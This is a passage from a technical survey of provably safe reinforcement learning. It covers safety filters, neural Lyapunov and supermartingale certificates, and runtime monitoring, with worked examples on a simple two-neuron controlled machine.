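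The other way is to put the filter inside the policy as a projection layer, as PS2-RL does. The training algorithm then needs the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed action. At x = 4.5, this derivative is exactly zero for every proposal above −0.65. With several motors, it is zero in the direction of the correction. An imperfect critic can't make up for this, because the gradient vanishes in the layer itself.

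Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same with a filter in the environment as with a projection layer. For one family of algorithms, those with stochastic policies and a critic that rates states instead of actions, every training update is identical too. With deterministic policies, the filter in the environment clearly did better on three of four simulated tasks, and several runs with the projection layer failed to converge.

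Training with the filter as part of the environment can also fail. Kushwaha and Biron found that learning sometimes stopped on a cart-pole task. If the filter overrides most of the action range early in training, the critic learns that the choice of action makes no difference, and the policy stops changing.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. At x = 4.5, the penalty is then 0.42 times its weight for a proposal of 0 and 2.40 times its weight for a proposal of 0.9, so training can favor the first. In Kushwaha and Biron's experiment, no run stalled once they added such a penalty and trained the critic on the proposed actions. The penalty weight must be chosen carefully, though, because large weights made the policy for a pendulum much worse in Markgraf and colleagues' tests.

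A penalty in the reward doesn't restore the missing derivative in a projection layer, so researchers add the size of the correction directly to the policy's loss. This penalty moves the proposed action towards the edge of the permitted range but never further inside, and it ignores corrections that the action will require later. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a separate critic that estimates the total future correction. The critic worked better on two balancing tasks and a building's energy management, where safe actions also tend to be good ones. The direct penalty worked better for steering around obstacles, where the shortest path runs along the edge of the safe region.

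With the better of the two remedies, the projection layer always matched or outperformed the filter in the environment with a penalty. But training took 3 to 12 times as long, mostly because each update required differentiating through the optimisation.

Even without aliasing, a filter can reduce performance by blocking safe actions that the best policy would use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* argues that this loss is avoidable if the filter is permissive enough. At x = 4.5, for example, the filter with γ = 0.5 blocks a safe push of −0.5 that the filter with γ = 1 allows.

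## Lyapunov functions and proofs of stability

A safety filter can keep the two-neuron machine from crashing and still let it creep from 4.5 towards 5, because a barrier condition does not require progress. To prove that a system returns to its target, control engineers use a Lyapunov function, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the underlying theory in 1892. The function gives every state a number, like an energy, and the proof shows that the closed loop lowers this number at every step until the system comes to rest.

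### The conditions and the region they certify

For a system that moves in steps and has its target at 0, V is a Lyapunov function on a region if it meets three conditions there:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state
- V(next x) < V(x) at every state other than 0

For continuous motion dx/dt = f(x), the last condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0, which means that V falls at every moment.

The region of attraction contains all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. Checking the conditions on some region X doesn't prove that all of X lies in the region of attraction, because a run may leave X. Suppose another policy for the machine, u = −2.1x, turns every small x into −0.9x, so that V = x² falls by 19% per step. If an engineer has checked only the range from −0.1 to 0.4, a run that starts at 0.4 leaves that range on its first step, when it moves to −0.36.

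A sublevel set, which contains all states where V is below some level c, avoids this problem. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) gives the proof for discrete-time systems. The proof requires c to be small enough that V is at least c at every state outside X that the system could reach from X in one step. If the system starts in X with V below c, V falls, so it is still below c after the step. The next state must therefore be in X, because V would be at least c if it were outside. The same argument applies to every later step.

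The run also converges to the target. V falls at every step and can't go below zero, so it approaches some limit. If that limit were above zero, the run would always stay at least some fixed distance from the target. Because V and the closed loop are continuous, V would then fall by at least some fixed amount per step and eventually become negative. The limit is therefore zero, and only the target has V = 0.

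For the two-neuron machine, V = x² is a Lyapunov function on the states with |x| below 5, because it falls at every non-zero state there. Within 2 of the target, each step multiplies V by 0.49, and from the other states the distance shrinks by the argument in the first section. The set where V is below 25 is therefore a certified region of attraction. No larger region would be correct, because V stays at 25 when x = 5.

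A poorly shaped V certifies a smaller region. Let V be x² for positive x and 4x² for negative x. This function also meets the conditions for every |x| below 5, but its largest sublevel set in that range runs only from −2.5 to 5.

### Why sampled states are not enough

Checking V only at sampled states leaves the same gaps as the 99 queries in the section on black boxes, since a network that pushes the wrong way only near 4.85 would pass. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, close the gaps between grid points with a margin. If every state is within τ of a grid point, and the change in V varies by at most L per unit of distance, it is enough that at each grid point

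V(next x) − V(x) < −Lτ

For the machine, L is 2.04. With grid points 0.1 apart, τ is 0.05, so V must fall by more than Lτ = 0.102. The test passes at 4.9, where V falls by 0.196, but fails at 0.4, where V still falls but only by 0.082. It passes at all grid points from 0.5 to 4.9 and fails at all those closer to the target. With a grid ten times finer, it passes from 0.15 upwards. The test fails at the target on any grid, because the fall in V shrinks to zero there.

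The test's result also depends on the slope bound L. Berkenkamp and colleagues' general formula combines separate bounds for V, the dynamics and the policy, which gives L = 28 for the machine instead of 2.04. With this L and points 0.1 apart, the test passes only from 1.7 to 4.1.

### Berkenkamp and colleagues: expanding a safe region

Berkenkamp and colleagues wanted an agent to learn on a real system without ever leaving its region of attraction. They assume that the engineer has a rough model of the dynamics and a policy that stabilises the system close to the target. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction, learns the error in the rough model. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

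1. For each state and action on a grid, compute the highest value that V could plausibly have after the step.
2. Find the policy with the largest sublevel set in which even this pessimistic value passes the margin test.
3. Inside that set, try an action that is safe and informative, and update the model with the result.

If the uncertainties are well calibrated, then with a chosen probability, such as 95%, every region the algorithm computes lies inside the true region of attraction. In a simulation, the method trained a neural network to balance a pendulum, and the pendulum never fell during training.

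This is reinforcement learning with a learned model, and the learning itself produces V. If the machine incurs a cost of x² at each step, the total future cost from any |x| up to 2 is x²/0.51. After one step, this total has fallen by exactly x², the cost of that step. The total future cost is therefore a Lyapunov function whenever the cost per step is positive away from the target, but a network's estimate of it still needs checking.

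*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), an earlier paper with a fixed policy, shows why model uncertainty matters. A pendulum model with the wrong mass and friction produced a "safe" region that included unsafe states. The method that learned the model's error produced a smaller region that excluded them.

### The learner and the verifier

Berkenkamp and colleagues take V as given when they analyse safety. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train V and the controller together, for systems with known equations in continuous time:

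1. Start the controller as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller designed for a linear approximation of the system near the target. Start V as a random network.
2. Adjust both to reduce the average violation, max(0, −V) + max(0, dV/dt), over sampled states, plus V(0)².
3. Ask a solver to search the whole region for a state where V is not positive or does not fall.
4. If it finds any, add them to the samples and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

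Suppose the learner for the two-neuron machine keeps V = x² and starts with the controller u = −0.1x. The next state is 1.1x, so V grows by 21%, and the solver might return x = 1 as a violation. Training then strengthens the controller's push. Once the push is slightly more than 0.2|x|, V falls at every non-zero state with |x| below 5, and the loop ends.

The solver, dReal, never misses a real violation, but within a small tolerance it may report one that doesn't exist. False reports do no harm, since they only add training points. Chang and colleagues applied the method to drone landing, path following and balancing robots with several links, and obtained larger certified regions than LQR or polynomial methods. The controllers they found were almost always linear.

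Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) later pointed out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the method does not force the controller to output the resting action at the target. The target may therefore not be a resting point, so the claim of convergence to it is unsound. The solver's check can't reveal this because it skips a tiny ball around the target.

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) adapted the loop to systems whose state changes in discrete time steps. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) added another network to learn the unknown dynamics. Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024), and then Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, replaced general solvers with bound propagation and branch-and-bound. Shi and colleagues also used branch-and-bound during training.

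### Larger regions with Zubov's theorem

Most of these methods train inside a fixed box, which limits the region they can certify. Li and colleagues remove the box using Zubov's theorem, which describes a function W that is 0 at the target and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. One such function is W = tanh(aD), where a is a positive constant and D is the system's distance from the target, added up over the whole future run.

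For the two-neuron machine, D is 6.7 when it starts at 2, 85.5 when it starts at 4.9, and infinite when it starts at 5, where it stays forever. With a = 0.01, the corresponding values of W are 0.07, 0.69 and 1. A network that has learned W can therefore also be used to locate the edge of the region. Li and colleagues use it to choose training states on both sides of the current edge, and they widen the training box whenever a successful simulated run leaves it. In a second stage, a gradient search looks for states where V does not fall, and further training corrects V there.

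Li and colleagues compared the volumes of the resulting regions with those from the two earlier methods. The volumes can be compared only within a row, because their units depend on the state variables.

| System | State variables | Yang (2024) | Shi | Li and colleagues | Evidence for the last region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 71 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof in 3.6 s |
| Path tracking, wider steering range | 2 | 24 | 15 | 122 | Proof in 3.8 s |
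| Cart-pole | 4 | not tested | 0.93 | 306 | Proof in 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million | Search found no violation |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | not tested | not tested | 1.2 billion | Simulated runs |

The gains are large, but the evidence is weakest for the largest volumes. To verify the smaller systems, Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to handle the derivatives in the continuous-time condition. On a two-variable oscillator, the extended verifier finished in four seconds, while dReal took eleven hours. For the planar quadrotor, they could prove only that the system never leaves a smaller set, and the proof took 58 hours.

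On the full quadrotor, more than a million simulated runs all converged, yet a long search could often still find states where V did not decrease. Any such state invalidates the proof, even though it does not mean that a run diverges. On cart-pole, every simulated run also converged after the first stage, but no controller passed formal verification until after the second stage, when all of them did. Without the first stage, no controller passed even the simulation test.

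### Networks that are positive by design

The loop becomes simpler if V is positive whatever its weights are. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested several such designs, which leave only the decrease condition to verify. The most successful, called a PLNet, is

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where G is a network that changes the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν, both above zero. V is therefore 0 at the target, at least ½μ²‖x‖² elsewhere, and at most ½ν²‖x‖². *PolarNet* (2026) goes further with a network that can have only one flat point. At any other flat point, the gradient of V would be zero, so V could not fall there in continuous time.

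To verify that the Lyapunov function decreases, Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the state space into cells, enclose the dynamics in each cell between linear bounds, and give the problem to a mixed-integer solver. They then expand the verified region ring by ring, without retraining, until a ring fails the check. The table gives the average certified area over five runs, before and after this expansion.

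| Form of V | Pendulum | Path tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 / 194 | 9.8 / 16.0 |
| Quadratic formula | 60 / 324 | 12.1 / 55.8 |
| PLNet | 132 / 821 | 13.6 / 24.2 |

On the pendulum, the PLNet needed one round of training and verification per run, while the ordinary network needed more than five on average. On path tracking, the region certified with a quadratic V was more than twice as large as the PLNet's after expansion, so a more flexible V does not always give a larger region. Both systems have only two state variables, and the controllers have 177 parameters.

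These controllers did not learn from rewards by trial and error. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train theirs to imitate an LQR controller and then to satisfy the decrease condition. Li and colleagues borrow the two-network structure of reinforcement learning but train on known equations and Zubov's conditions. They also report that earlier methods depend on a carefully tuned initialization from LQR or reinforcement learning. These results show that engineers can build neural controllers with proofs of stability, but not that a policy trained only for reward would pass verification.

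### The excluded neighbourhood of the target

Most of these proofs exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, because V and its decrease both approach zero there. A tiny approximation error can then hide the decrease, as in the grid test.

For the two-neuron machine, the coarser grid proves that V falls whenever |x| is between 0.45 and 4.95. A machine that starts in this range must therefore come within 0.45 of the target. It may then move away, but a single step multiplies its distance by at most 1.2, so it gets no further than 0.54. From there V falls again. The machine eventually stays within 0.54 of the target. Engineers call this practical stability, and it is enough for many machines, although it doesn't prove that the machine settles at the target.

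Li and colleagues exclude a sublevel set, V ≤ c₁, instead of a ball or box. If V falls everywhere between c₁ and a higher level c₂, a continuous run that starts below c₂ enters the inner set in finite time and can't leave it, because leaving would require V to rise where it can only fall.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, cover the excluded ball around the target with a second proof. Close to the target, the closed loop is nearly linear. They choose a quadratic function that the linear part lowers at a rate of at least λr², where r is the distance to the target, while the rest of the dynamics can raise it at a rate of at most Kr³. The function therefore falls whenever r is below λ/K. If the excluded ball is small enough, every run that enters it converges to the target. K depends on how sharply the dynamics curve, which Hu and colleagues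 estimate from densely sampled states, so a sharper curve between the samples would invalidate this second proof.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, also analyse the neighbourhood of the target separately. They add a quadratic term to V and choose it so that V falls there. Their method estimates the region of attraction of a system that is already stable, without training a controller.

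### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

Many tasks require a system to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one on the way. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two requirements in one function, for the docking spacecraft described earlier. For some levels α > β and some ε > 0, it must satisfy:

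- V ≤ β at every starting state
- V ≥ α at every unsafe state
- V falls by at least ε at every step from a non-goal state where V ≤ β

Until the craft reaches the goal, V stays at or below β, so the craft can't be in an unsafe state. V can't keep falling by ε forever because it has a lower limit, so the craft must reach the goal. For the two-neuron machine, V = |x| works with β = 4.9, α = 8 and ε = 0.02, if the goal is to come within 0.1 of the target.

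The spacecraft's policy started with reinforcement learning, but the certified policy is a retrained version. Mandal and colleagues first trained networks of various sizes with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, and ran each 4,000 times. Most docked in every run or nearly every run, but their compliance with the speed limit was erratic. Networks with two layers of 16, 32, 64 and 200 neurons obeyed it in 30%, 5%, 100% and 92% of runs, respectively. For the proofs, the researchers chose two layers of 20 neurons and retrained this policy together with V to minimise violations of the three conditions. The verifier Marabou supplied counterexamples for the retraining until it found none.

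Even with such small networks, the basic loop succeeded in only one of 25 attempts of up to 12 hours each, for starts within 1 metre of the target in each direction, though two changes helped.

The first, filtering, fixes V at a low value in the goal region and a high value in the unsafe region, so the network only has to learn V in between. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, and a step into the goal always counts as progress. With filtering, all five attempts succeeded for starts within 2 metres, taking about two hours on average. Two of five succeeded for 3 metres, and none succeeded for 4.

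The second, composition, builds a chain of policies. The researchers certify a policy for starting points close to the target, then train another that only has to bring the craft from further away into the first policy's certified region. A simple switch selects the policy at run time. A chain of five policies, for starting points within 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 metres, took a little over nine hours to train and verify.

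In the original task, the craft starts up to 150 metres away, so 11 metres still covers only a small part of it. The proof also gives only a loose limit on how long the craft takes to arrive. Mandal and colleagues set ε to one ten-millionth, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, whereas most of the simulated networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

### A wrapper for any base policy

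Instead of certifying a learned policy, an engineer can combine it with a controller that is already known to reach the goal. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, call their version CALF-Wrapper, short for "critic as Lyapunov function". It uses a trained base policy, the critic that estimates this policy's future return, and a fallback controller. At each step outside the goal region, the wrapper lets the base policy act in two cases:

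- The critic's estimate exceeds the stored record by at least a fixed threshold ν. The new estimate then becomes the record.
- A random draw permits it. The probabilities of these draws shrink over time, and their sum over an infinite run is finite.

In all other cases, the fallback controller acts. The designers cap the critic's estimate, so the record can rise by ν only a limited number of times. Because the probabilities have a finite sum, the random draws also allow only finitely many base actions, with probability 1, so after some point only the fallback acts. If the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, so does the combined controller.

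This argument holds for any base policy, even an untrained one, but it proves nothing about how that policy behaves on its own. The theorem also gives no deadline for arrival. In the pendulum experiment, the cap was 0, ν was 0.0155 and an episode lasted 200 steps. If the critic's first estimate were −300, the record could rise about 19,000 times, so the theorem alone does not guarantee arrival within an episode. A second theorem gives probabilities for arrival times under stronger assumptions, but these were not computed in the experiments.

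The measured results were still good. The base policies came from reinforcement learning, and the fallback controllers were designed separately. The best pendulum policy reached the goal in 77% of runs on its own and in all 100 runs with the wrapper on a cautious setting. The wrapped policy's average return was −215, compared with −341 for the base policy and −373 for the fallback. But with a poor base policy and a setting that relied on it for most of the episode, the wrapper reached the goal in only 12% of runs.

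The wrapper does not prevent unsafe states, and from some of them the machine can no longer reach the goal. If a base policy pushes the two-neuron machine the wrong way when it is 4.9 from its target, the machine moves to 6.88, and no fallback can bring it back. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires a fallback that works from every state. An engineer could first add a safety filter that keeps the machine within 4.9 of its target. The two-neuron policy would then be a valid fallback, because it can return the machine to the target from every state in that range.

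## Certificates for environments with chance

A Lyapunov function has to fall at every step of every run. Wind, friction or sensor noise can make it rise at some steps, however good the policy is. Suppose a random disturbance shifts the two-neuron machine by +0.5 or −0.5 after each action, with equal probability and independently of earlier steps. From 2.5, the worst next position is 1.2 × 2.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so a machine that starts within 2.5 of its target stays within that distance. But from 3, nine disturbances of +0.5 in a row carry it past 4.8. This has a probability of 1 in 512, and no policy can rule it out, because the motor already pushes with full strength. If the disturbance followed a normal distribution, a single large one could carry the machine past 4.8 from any starting point.

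When an environment involves chance, a proof can only put an upper bound on the probability of failure. The probabilistic shields described earlier calculate this probability for each state of a finite model. For continuous states, researchers use a function whose value falls on average as the system runs.

### The conditions

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its current value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a certificate of this kind for systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region first. For a required probability p below 1, the function V must satisfy four conditions:

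- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than V by at least some fixed ε > 0.

If such a V exists, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least p from every starting state. This bound depends only on the ratio between V's values at the start and in the unsafe region, so V can have any scale.

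For the machine, let the goal be |x| ≤ 1, the danger |x| ≥ 4.8, and V = x². When |x| is at most 2, the next position is 0.7x plus or minus 0.5, so the expected next value of V is 0.49x² + 0.25. From 1.5, for example, where V is 2.25, the machine moves to 1.55 or 0.55. V becomes 2.40 or 0.30, and the average is 1.35. For x above 2, the expected next value is (1.2x − 1)² + 0.25, which is lower than x² up to x = 4.87. So V falls by at least 0.13 per step on average between the goal and 4.8.

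### Deriving the bound

Let M be the least value of V in the unsafe region, and stop each run as soon as it reaches the goal or V reaches M. After any number of steps, the average of V over all possible runs is at most its starting value V(x₀). If a share q of the runs has reached danger, those runs alone contribute at least qM to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So qM ≤ V(x₀), or

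probability of ever reaching danger before the goal ≤ V(x₀) / M

The argument works for any number of steps, so the bound has no time limit. The runs also end, because each step until then lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε on average, and V can't fall below zero. A run therefore lasts at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average.

Starting from 1.5, the machine has at most a 9.8% chance (2.25/23.04) of reaching danger and at least a 90.2% chance of reaching the goal safely. A run takes at most 17 steps on average.

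### Why the bound is loose

The true risk from 1.5 is zero. If |x| is at most 1.67, the next distance is at most 0.7 × 1.67 + 0.5 = 1.67, so the machine never gets further away than that. From 3, the certificate's bound is 39%, while the true risk is about 0.3%.

The bound is loose because it uses only the average of V and not the fact that one disturbance can move the machine by at most 0.5. A system that jumped from 1.5 to 4.8 with a probability of 9.8%, and otherwise to 0, would have the same average, and the bound would be exact for it.

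The bound is tighter if V is zero up to a distance of 2.5 and |x| − 2.5 beyond it. The average of this V never rises before the machine reaches danger, and it gives a risk of 0 when the machine starts at 1.5 and at most 22% when it starts at 3. It doesn't prove arrival, though, because it can't fall between 1 and 2.5, where it is flat. Adding x²/100 to V restores the steady decrease but raises the risk bound for a start at 1.5 from 0 to 0.9%.

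Certificates can also depend on time. From 3, danger is at least nine steps away, so the risk within eight steps is zero, but a V that depends only on the state can't express this. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) use a separate function for each number of remaining steps in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*. Each function approximates the probability of success from below, and the proof subtracts the accumulated approximation errors from the final bound. Mazouz and colleagues show that the certificate of Žikelić and colleagues is a special case of theirs. Their method searches for polynomials instead of neural networks.

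### Checking a neural certificate on a grid

Žikelić and colleagues train V and the policy together as neural networks, in the same loop of learner and verifier that finds Lyapunov functions. The last layer of V keeps it from going negative. Interval bounds on each cell of a grid settle the conditions for starting and unsafe states. For the average decrease, the verifier uses a grid test like that of Berkenkamp and colleagues. At each grid point, it requires

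expected V(next x) < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

Here τ is again the largest distance from any state to a grid point, and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. To bound the expected value of V, the verifier divides the range of the noise into small cells, multiplies the probability of each cell by an upper bound on V for noise in that cell, and adds up the results. This calculation requires a known noise distribution.

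For the machine, the engineer can cap V at 23.04, since higher values make no difference. The steepest slope of V is then 9.6, and K is 9.6 × (1.2 × 1.5 + 1) = 26.9. The smallest average decrease is now 0.26, at the edge of the goal, so τ must be below 0.0097. The grid therefore needs about 400 points, even for a single state variable.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with two-layer networks and a three-hour limit. It certified success probabilities of 93.3% on a linear system with two state variables, 92.1% on a pendulum and 90.4% on a collision-avoidance task. A simpler version, which certified arrival and accounted for danger only afterwards, certified 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

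The experiments also included policies trained with very little reinforcement learning. With these policies fixed, the loop found no certificate on any task. When it could change the policy, it certified 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance but still failed on the pendulum. As with the Lyapunov methods, the certified policy has usually been retrained.

### Logarithmic certificates

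A success probability of 99.9999% requires V to be at most 1 at the starting states and at least a million at the unsafe ones. If the machine starts within 1.5 of the target, these states are 3.3 apart, so V needs a slope of about 300,000 somewhere, and the grid becomes impractically fine. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. It then has to rise only from 0 to 13.8, which needs a slope of 4.2. The decrease condition becomes

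ln(expected value of e^V(next x)) ≤ V(x) − ε

The exponential of this network is an ordinary certificate, so the guarantee is the same. The grid can be coarser because the safety margin at each point is proportional to the certificate's value there, whereas the ordinary test uses the steepest region's margin at every point. In a worked example with a required probability of 99.99%, the grid points can be more than 60 times further apart in each direction.

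Their second improvement is a tighter limit on the slope of a network. The usual limit is the product of the layers' largest possible effects, which is 1 for the two-neuron policy, although its true maximum slope is 0.5. The tighter limit uses the fact that ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|. For the z half, the layers can be multiplied exactly, and the effects of the two neurons cancel to 0. The |z| half still has a limit of 1, so the combined limit is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the true maximum. Badings and colleagues also weight each neuron by its influence on later layers.

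The table gives the highest target probability the loop certified within 30 minutes in at least eight of ten attempts. The lowest target tried was 80%.

| Task, two state variables each | Ordinary certificate and slope limits | With both improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | None | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Pendulum | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
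| Collision avoidance | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |

With three state variables, the method certified 99.9999% on one task in under eight minutes and 99.99% on another. With four, it reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts. It also worked with policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, although policies trained for longer tended to take slightly more time to verify.

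*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous motion and to tasks in which the system must stay in the goal region after reaching it. For one state variable with drift f and noise of strength g, the average rate of change of V is

f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x)

The second term is the effect of the noise. For V = x² it equals g², much as the disturbance of ±0.5 added 0.25 to the average in the example. Because this term contains the second derivative of V, V cannot be a ReLU network. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds interval bounds for these conditions into the training objective. Once the objective reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and no separate verification is needed. This worked for systems with up to five state variables.

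### Value functions as certificates

As shown earlier, the total future cost of a policy can serve as a Lyapunov function. In environments with chance, we can similarly use the value function, which gives the expected return from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, a constant minus this value function is a valid certificate.

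Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step in a goal region that it never leaves, and nothing elsewhere. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value in the goal is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. States three, two and one steps away have values of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and 10 × 0.9 = 9. The difference between 10 and the state's value therefore falls at every step as the agent approaches the goal, from 2.71 to 1.9, 1 and finally 0. If the agent's movements are random, the difference still falls on average.

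The theorems cover any requirement in linear temporal logic, including visiting a place again and again. They assume that the policy meets the requirement with probability 1, so the certificate doesn't measure a small remaining risk. They also assume that the relevant expected waiting times have a common upper limit. The engineer has to supply a set of states that the policy never leaves.

Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a maze of 20 by 20 cells in which a third of attempted moves slip sideways. For each of eight specifications, they calculated the exact values of one policy that always succeeds and one that may fail. The certificates for all eight policies that always succeed passed the check, and the other eight failed. Deep reinforcement learning only estimates the value function, and nobody has yet shown that such estimates are accurate enough. But a wrong estimate can't produce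 a false proof, because the conditions are checked afterwards and any function that meets them is valid.

### Proved bounds and estimated bounds

If 300 independent test runs from 1.5 all avoided danger, the rule of three would limit the risk to 1% with 95% confidence. This bound is much tighter than the certificate's 9.8% and requires no knowledge of the noise, but the certificate's bound has no sampling error and holds for runs of any length. A certificate for a success rate of 99.9999% also replaces the roughly three million test runs without a failure that would be needed to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

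Some certificates combine proof and sampling. For systems with ten state variables, where a grid would be too large, Kong and colleagues train V on sampled states. They can then say with high confidence that the conditions hold in all but a small part of the state space. Any violation in that part could invalidate the risk bound, so the result is weaker than a proof.

A proof guarantees its bound only for the noise model it assumes. Suppose the disturbance on the machine is still +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, but keeps the same sign for a whole run, like a steady wind. Half of all runs starting from 3 then reach danger, which exceeds the certificate's bound of 39%. Tests under the real disturbance would have revealed this quickly.

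### Certificates for uncertain models

If an engineer knows only a range for some quantity in the model, one certificate may cover the whole range. Suppose the machine's growth factor is between 1.2 and 1.25, the value for the heavier load. For every factor in this range, x² decreases on average when x is between 1 and 3.87. The machine must reach or pass 3.87 before it can reach 4.8, so starting from 1.5, the risk is at most 2.25/3.87², or 15%, for any growth factor in the range.

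*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) automates this by treating each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, so V can take a different form for each parameter value. The program divides the range of parameters into boxes and tries to prove for each box either that some policy meets the specification or that none does. It splits any box where it can prove neither.

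They tested it on a random walk that had to reach a distant region with at least 90% probability. In three versions with one or two unknown parameters, the program settled at least 85% of the parameter range within 15 minutes. The program handles only polynomial models and certificates. The policy it finds may also depend on the parameter values, so someone may have to measure those values before using the policy.

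### Monitoring a certificate during use

The environment may also change after the proof. The model monitor of Fulton and Platzer detects a transition that the model rules out, but with random disturbances a single bad step is usually possible in the model too. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, collect evidence over many steps by means of a betting game:

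1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each step, choose a stake between 0 and 1 from the observations so far.
3. Compare the change in V with the change that the certificate allows on average. The difference, scaled so that it is never below −1, is the score.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + stake × score.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

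As long as the certificate holds, no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average. The wealth is then a non-negative supermartingale, so the bound derived above applies to it. With δ = 5%, the chance that the wealth ever rises from 1 to 20 is at most 1/20, however long the monitor runs.

In their example, a robot climbs towards a target and slips back at each step with probability 1/4. A slip scores ¾ and a step forward scores −¼. With a stake of 1, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.75 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.75, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. If a steeper slope raised the slip probability to 3/4, the wealth would typically reach 20 in about nine steps.

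The guarantee covers only false alarms. How quickly the monitor detects a real violation has to be measured by experiment. In Giacobbe and colleagues' experiments, betting strategies that gave more weight to recent observations and nearby states detected local violations better. The monitor can test the certificate only in states that the system visits. With the heavier load, x² no longer falls on average beyond 3.87, but a machine that starts at 1.5 never gets further than 2 from its target, so its monitor collects no evidence of the fault. If someone later starts the same machine at 4, the monitor has to detect the fault when the machine is already close to danger.

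## What a safety proof assumes, and how far the methods scale

A monitor is useful because a correct proof can rest on a false assumption. The proof that the two-neuron machine never crashes from a starting distance of 4.9 or less assumes that the next distance is 1.2x + u and that a distance above 8 is the only danger. It also assumes that the network receives the true distance, that the computer computes the formulas exactly, and that nobody changes the weights. Each assumption can fail independently.

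### The dynamics

Suppose the growth factor is really 1.3. A full push can then keep the machine from moving farther out only if 1.3x − 1 is at most x, which limits x to 3.33 instead of 5. From 4.9 the machine moves to 5.37, 5.98, 6.78 and 7.81, and crashes at step 5. The proof contains no mistake, but its conclusion is false for this machine because it assumed a different growth factor.

For a growth factor a, the limit is 1/(a − 1). A factor of 1.21 lowers it to 4.76, so an error of less than 1% in the model can make the claim about 4.9 false.

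The best way to handle an uncertain model is to prove the claim for a range of models, as the certificate for growth factors from 1.2 to 1.25 did. For every factor from 1.2 to 1.3, a machine that starts within 3.3 of its target stays within that distance. If the machine is at most 2 from its target, each step leaves at most 80% of the distance. Beyond 2, a step changes the distance from x to ax − 1, where a is the growth factor, and the new distance is smaller than x. The permitted starting range is about a third smaller than in a proof for 1.2 alone, even if the true factor is 1.2. Robust shields similarly accept tighter restrictions to cover intervals of probabilities, and model monitors can raise an alarm when observations leave the assumed range.

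A range of growth factors covers only the kind of error the engineer thought of. If the motor responds one step late, the machine drifts from 4.9 to 5.88 before the first push takes effect, and varying the growth factor between 1.2 and 1.3 doesn't account for that delay. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. They list as an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to one closed loop or to a whole set of possible environments.

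### The specification

The requirement that |x| never exceeds 8 does not protect a person standing 3 units from the target. A machine that starts at 4.9 passes that point on its way to the target, and the proof remains valid even if the machine hits the person, because the collision does not violate the requirement.

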